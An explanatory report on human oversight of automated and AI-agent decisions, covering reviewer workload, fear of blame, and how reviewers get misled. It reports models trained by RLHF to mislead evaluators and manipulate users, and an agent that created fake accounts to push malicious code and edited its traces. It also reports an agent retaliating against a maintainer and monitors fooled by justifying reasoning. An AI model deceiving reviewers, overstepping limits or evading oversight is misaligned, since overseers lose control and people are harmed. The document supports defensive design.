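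Rules on automated decisions can also apply to decisions that a person reviews. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court considered whether a lending decision formally made by another company depended decisively on the automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

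### Authority, time and fear of blame

The EDPS's 2025 guidance gives interface design a fairly small role. It offers practical advice rather than legal interpretation, for organisations that already have a person in the loop. Screens should be clear without overloading the reviewer with detail, and even a colour can encourage hasty acceptance. Most of the other advice concerns the reviewer's job, which should come with enough time, decent working conditions, practice with examples of the system failing, and the power to overrule it without fear of punishment. Outside auditors should check how often reviewers simply follow the system. One audit found that Spanish police accepted the risk ratings of VioGén, a system for domestic violence cases, 95% of the time.

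Staffing can limit how much a review screen helps, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. If an official has seven hours for 60 cases and a proper check takes ten minutes, the official can check only 42 and approves the other 18 unchecked.

| Arrangement | Cases checked, of 60 | Errors caught when checked | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present screen | 42 | 80% | 56% |
| Better screen, same time per case | 42 | 90% | 63% |
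| Better screen, 15 minutes per case | 28 | 90% | 42% |
| Present screen, enough staff to check everything | 60 | 80% | 80% |

An office does worse with the better screen if the screen takes longer to read and nobody hires more staff. This is plausible, since Hossain and colleagues' fuller screens also slowed people down. The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly across cases, so an official who could quickly spot the risky ones would do better than calculated.

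Incentives can undermine review even when the reviewer has enough time. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and benefit records to find supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review because managers set targets for volume. The guidance also describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Although the interface did not stop them from choosing differently, they were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

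Fear of blame works like a biased threshold. Suppose an official thinks the software is wrong with probability p and cares only about avoiding blame. Overruling it is the safer choice only when:

p > blame for a wrong override ÷ (blame for a wrong override + blame for a wrong acceptance)

If wrongly overruling the software and wrongly following it bring equal blame, the official overrules it whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overruling it brings four times as much blame, the official needs to be 80% sure that the software is wrong. The formula does not include the harm to the person whose case is being decided. McClune argues that current systems penalise the person who overrides them, while the law relies on that person to speak up.

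After an accident, investigators often blame the reviewer for missing an alert that the organisation had buried among hundreds of others. The EDPS recommends looking for the cause in the whole system. Otherwise, reviewers learn to protect themselves with paperwork, and the reasons they must give for their decisions are used to assign blame.

A second reviewer can spread responsibility. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person sees the first person's decision, from two independent reviews. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors and either can stop a decision, together they catch 84%. They will catch fewer if they share blind spots or a manager, and the second person in a sequence may rely on the first as readily as on the machine.

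Planting errors in officials' cases could help an agency tell whether they miss errors because of the review screen or because of their working conditions. Officials would see the same kinds of errors on the same screen twice, once among their daily cases and once in a quiet session with ample time and no consequences for overruling the software. If they caught 80% in the quiet session and 30% in their daily work, redesigning the buttons would be a poor first step. If they caught 30% both times, more time and protection from blame would not be enough, and the agency would have to examine the evidence on the screen or the officials' training.

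## Experiments and incidents in which reviewers were misled

Most of the errors that doctors and officials overlooked were accidental. But an attacker, or an AI system itself, can deliberately arrange what a reviewer sees so that a bad request looks like a good one. The evidence on this comes from a few experiments and incidents, and in most of the experiments nobody was asked to approve or reject an action.

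### Noticing a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has corrupted the agent they are working with. Each of the 303 online participants did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. Every task contained an attack. In the hiring task, for example, an applicant's file distorted the agent's ranking of the candidates. Participants did not know the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

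| Warning that participants received | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |
| All three groups together | 14.1% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the 8.6%, but that figure describes only the group with the weakest warning, and just 24% of that group noticed the disclaimer. Only 2.7% could describe the attack correctly.

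The result for the alert is more worrying, because people reported nothing unusual three times out of four even though it interrupted their work with an instruction to look. The alert helped most when checking was easy. Noticing rose from 6% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert when the agent wrote a cover letter, and from 10% to 50% when it searched the web. When people had to check travel options or emails, noticing rose only from 8% or 9% to 15%. Each alert figure seems to rest on about 20 people, so the exact sizes mean little.

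People who missed an attack despite the reminders or alerts often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful product. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' green check marks may have had a similar effect. People who felt sure they could spot problems with AI noticed 8.0% of the attacks, and less confident people noticed 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

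Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed less than other participants. With only the disclaimer, the figures were 6.8% for technical professionals and 9.6% for the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

For the comparison between warnings, Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned about 100 people to each group, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the assignment was not fully random, the groups may have differed before they saw any warning. The percentages seem to count tasks rather than people, since another comparison lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack.

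None of these figures is a catch rate in the usual sense. Telling a researcher that something seemed odd is easier than rejecting the agent's work, and someone might reject an output without suspecting an attack. Every task included an attack, so nobody can calculate how often participants would have called an honest agent's output unusual.

### Training that rewards convincing mistakes

An AI system can mislead reviewers even when no attacker is involved. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve, without instructing the models to mislead anyone. They then gave evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training did not make the models better at answering questions about long texts or solving programming problems, but the rate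 at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

Those figures are out of date, because current models are far more capable and developers train them differently. The mechanism could still operate wherever reviewers' approval is used to train a model. When a reviewer accepts a convincing wrong answer, training rewards whatever made it convincing, and the next version of the model may do more of it.

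Later work suggests this can happen selectively. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users would reward manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who checked the average conversation would probably have missed the manipulation. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 may be an example from a real product. None of this work shows how convincing a current model's mistakes are to a hurried reviewer. To find out, researchers would have to repeat Wen and colleagues' test on a current model before and after such training.

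### How far the persuasion experiments apply

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The researchers were from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Part of the gap may be because people heard less argument from the covert chatbot, which had to wait for the topic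 to come up.

The 1-point result is reassuring about slow changes in political opinion, but less so about review. An agent that wants to send report.csv needs only one approval, not a change in the reviewer's beliefs that lasts eight weeks, and it can argue for that approval openly because explaining a request is part of its job. The 21-point result therefore seems more relevant to a screen where the reviewer can ask the agent why it wants to send the file.

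However, a reviewer can often check a specific action in a way that people cannot check a political opinion or an appeal for money. Anyone who opens report.csv will see the raw invoice rows, however well the agent argues. Persuasion should matter most when the evidence is missing or tedious to read, or when the question is a matter of judgment, such as whether a rewrite of a program goes too far. The experiment in which advisers with hidden instructions shifted people's preferences by up to 38 points is closer to reviewing an agent's actions, because one of the options was best. None of the three experiments measured how many bad actions people approved.

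A bare permission prompt has the advantage of giving an agent little room to argue for its action, though the format is poor in most other ways. A fuller screen could keep this advantage by showing the evidence first and the agent's argument only if the reviewer asks for it.

### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive a real reviewer. AISI was testing how well models could find protected data in a simulated network, and had given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. In the worst case, it proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub. According to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026), the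 project's developers had no connection with the test.

The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, saw a proposed code change (a pull request, or PR) and messages from accounts that seemed to belong to other people. The agent had created the accounts to pressure the maintainer. Willison quotes the institute's description of a second account "masquerading as another human user endorsing the PR". When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

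The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it safely in an isolated environment. iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle* describes a student who spotted the attack and later learned that he had been arguing with an AI agent. The maintainer may therefore have had a warning before refusing, and AISI's summary does not establish what first revealed that the code was malicious. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

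The case shows some conditions under which review worked. The maintainer could read the proposed code as well as the agent's description of it, other people could see the proposal and object, and the code would not enter the project unless somebody accepted it. One refusal is too little evidence to estimate how often reviewers catch problems.

The fake endorsement was an attack on the second opinion, a safeguard that many organisations rely on. Suppose 10% of the changes a project receives are malicious, and an honest colleague endorses 90% of good changes and 20% of malicious ones. After an endorsement, the chance that a change is malicious falls from 10% to about 2%. But if attackers can create an account to endorse every malicious change, the chance after an endorsement is about 11%. The endorsement looks the same on the reviewer's screen in both cases, but in the second it provides no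 reassurance.

People pressured reviewers to accept harmful changes before AI agents did. 404 Media's *xz backdoor bullying in open source software is a massive security vulnerability* describes a new contributor's proposed change to F-Droid, an app catalogue. The change offered a feature that users had often requested, but it would have introduced a security flaw. Other accounts pressed the maintainers to accept it. An AI agent can produce such accounts and messages more easily than a person can.

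Reviewers can also face pressure after they refuse a change. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that an agent allegedly published a disparaging post about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Matplotlib software library, after he rejected its contribution. The agent apologised the next day. In the setter model, such retaliation makes the outcome of rejecting a change worse for the reviewer, so a reviewer who expects it may accept a change they would otherwise refuse.

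### Why the agent's account was a poor guide

AISI later replayed the attack on a simulated internet so that nobody could be harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 correctly said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm.

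A reviewer cannot rely on asking an agent whether its plan is safe, because an agent that recognises the harm may still carry out the plan.

Reviewers may miss an attack even if they read the agent's reasoning. Only 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 often gave a bad reason for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated instructions for AI coding tools in the project's files as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human developers use such instructions too. A reviewer might have accepted this as a sensible check. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning seemed to justify its actions.

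The replays cover one attack by models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so they do not show how often an ordinary agent's explanation would mislead a reviewer. They are still a reason to base approval on what an agent has done and is about to do, regardless of what it says about its intentions.

### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 in a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea. No AI was involved. Several people had to approve what looked like a routine transfer from a wallet that Bybit kept offline for safety. Attackers had tampered with the wallet software, so the approvers' screens showed the transfer they expected, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

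An approver who carefully compared the amount and address on the screen with the planned transfer would have found nothing wrong. The failure was in the information shown to the approver, so a longer menu of choices or a text box would not have fixed it. Extra approvers would not have helped much either if they had all used the same software.

### Protecting what the reviewer sees

A designer can start by replacing the agent's description of an action with a record that the agent cannot edit. Hossain and colleagues' consequence-oriented screen used such a record. In the auditor's case, the record would show that report.csv came from the raw rows, even if the agent had called the file "summary".

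Such a record has to be fairly complete. Hossain and colleagues removed parts of their monitor to see which ones mattered. The table covers violations that depended on earlier steps. Its last column counts the forbidden actions that one agent carried out even though the monitor could block them.

| Condition | Violations found, of 80 | Forbidden actions carried out, of 120 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 | 6 |
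| No links between files and their sources | 48 | 18 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 16 | 31 |
| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 | 12 |
| Part of the record missing | 51 | 8 |

When part of the record was missing, the monitor still prevented most forbidden actions because it blocked whatever it could not assess. But the agent then completed only 77% of its harmless tasks, compared with 83% when the record was complete. Attackers who adapted to the monitor doubled the number of forbidden actions, and people with more time to study the monitor might increase it further.

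The system must also carry out exactly what the reviewer approved. An agent could get approval to send a harmless report.csv, then change its contents before sending it. To prevent this, software can compute a fingerprint of the recipient, the file's contents and the other details at the time of review, then block the action if the fingerprint has changed. Hossain and colleagues apply this principle by rechecking an action if its details change after review. They cite Yang Wang's work on "approval laundering", in which a coding agent's software executes something different from what the user approved.

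The Bybit theft shows that tying an approval to one specific transaction is not enough. The approvals were already tied in this way, because a digital signature is valid only for the exact data that someone signs, but the transaction was the attackers'. The system must also generate the on-screen description from the same data that it will execute.

If an attacker can alter the review screen, reviewers need evidence from a source the attacker does not control. For a large payment, a separate device could decode the transaction and describe its effect in plain words. Showing raw code on that device would help far less, because few approvers could read it. A different program could open report.csv and compare its columns with those the user allowed. A second AI model that reads only the first agent's summary would not provide independent evidence, because it could repeat any false claim in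 that summary.

The same principle applies to endorsements. A project could count approvals only from established accounts whose owners have confirmed their identity, and show other supportive comments without adding them up. This would make fake support less useful, though an attacker could still steal a trusted person's account.

These checks take time, so an organisation might reserve the second device or the second person for actions that it can't undo. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the check must also be quick. A reviewer can confirm an alert such as "this file contains invoice rows" in seconds, but "this action may be risky" leaves them to search for the problem.

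### Protecting what the answer carries back

Menu answers are safest when ordinary software, rather than the agent, interprets them. The screen can send a fixed code for "reject" to a program that blocks the action. Similarly, a form can accept only severities on its own list and only replacement files the user has allowed. If the agent wrote a button's label, approval should cover only the action recorded for that button. A label that mentions updating payment details must not authorise that update.

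The replays of the Mythos 5 attack suggest why enforcement should not depend on the agent's cooperation. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the agent's summary, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The model might have obeyed a direct instruction from a user more reliably than a prohibition in its summary, but a block in the software would have worked in either case.

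Free-form feedback is harder to protect because reviewers use it to say things the designer did not foresee. The system can at least record where the words came from. If a reviewer writes "What does this mean?" and pastes in the vendor's note, the note still comes from the vendor. A separate field for quoted material would make this easy to record. The software could then let a model without tool access explain the note, and prevent the acting agent from treating the note as an instruction.

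When a reviewer directly edits an agent's draft, the system should attribute only the edit to the reviewer and keep the original sources for the rest. Someone who corrects one figure has not written the other 300 words and may not have read them. If the system attributes the whole draft to the reviewer, any planted text in it gains the reviewer's authority as soon as they save the change.

Recording the source of each instruction doesn't help if the reviewer believes the attacker. A person who reads a false notice about a new bank account may type, in their own words, "Use the vendor's new account from now on." The instruction did come from the reviewer, so checking its source would not reveal the fraud. A company could require separate confirmation for any change of payment details, whoever requests it. It could also apply a reviewer's written answer only to the request under review, so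 that a mistaken comment about one invoice does not become a standing rule.

There is very little direct evidence on injection through the reviewer. Li and colleagues studied whether people notice deception, not whether they pass an attacker's instructions back to an agent. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment could only approve or deny. Jacob and colleagues tested restricted answers between AI models. In Nikolić and colleagues' design, the safety of approved text depends on the user's judgment, but they did not measure how often that judgment fails. The case for these defences therefore rests mainly on how the systems work and on experiments without human reviewers.

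In the nearest real case, the AISI incident, the agent sent people messages and files intended to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. If a maintainer had asked a coding assistant for an opinion on such a message, the attacker's text would have reached a system that works with the maintainer's permissions. AISI reports that the most serious attempts failed, but there were too few attempts to show how often reviewers would pass such text to an assistant.

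Researchers could measure this safely by planting a harmless instruction, such as one to add a particular word to the next reply, in the material that reviewers read. They could randomly assign reviewers to a menu, a form or a text box, then count how often the instruction appears in reviewers' answers and how often the agent follows it. Comparing a plain text box with one that keeps quoted material separate would show how much the separation helps.
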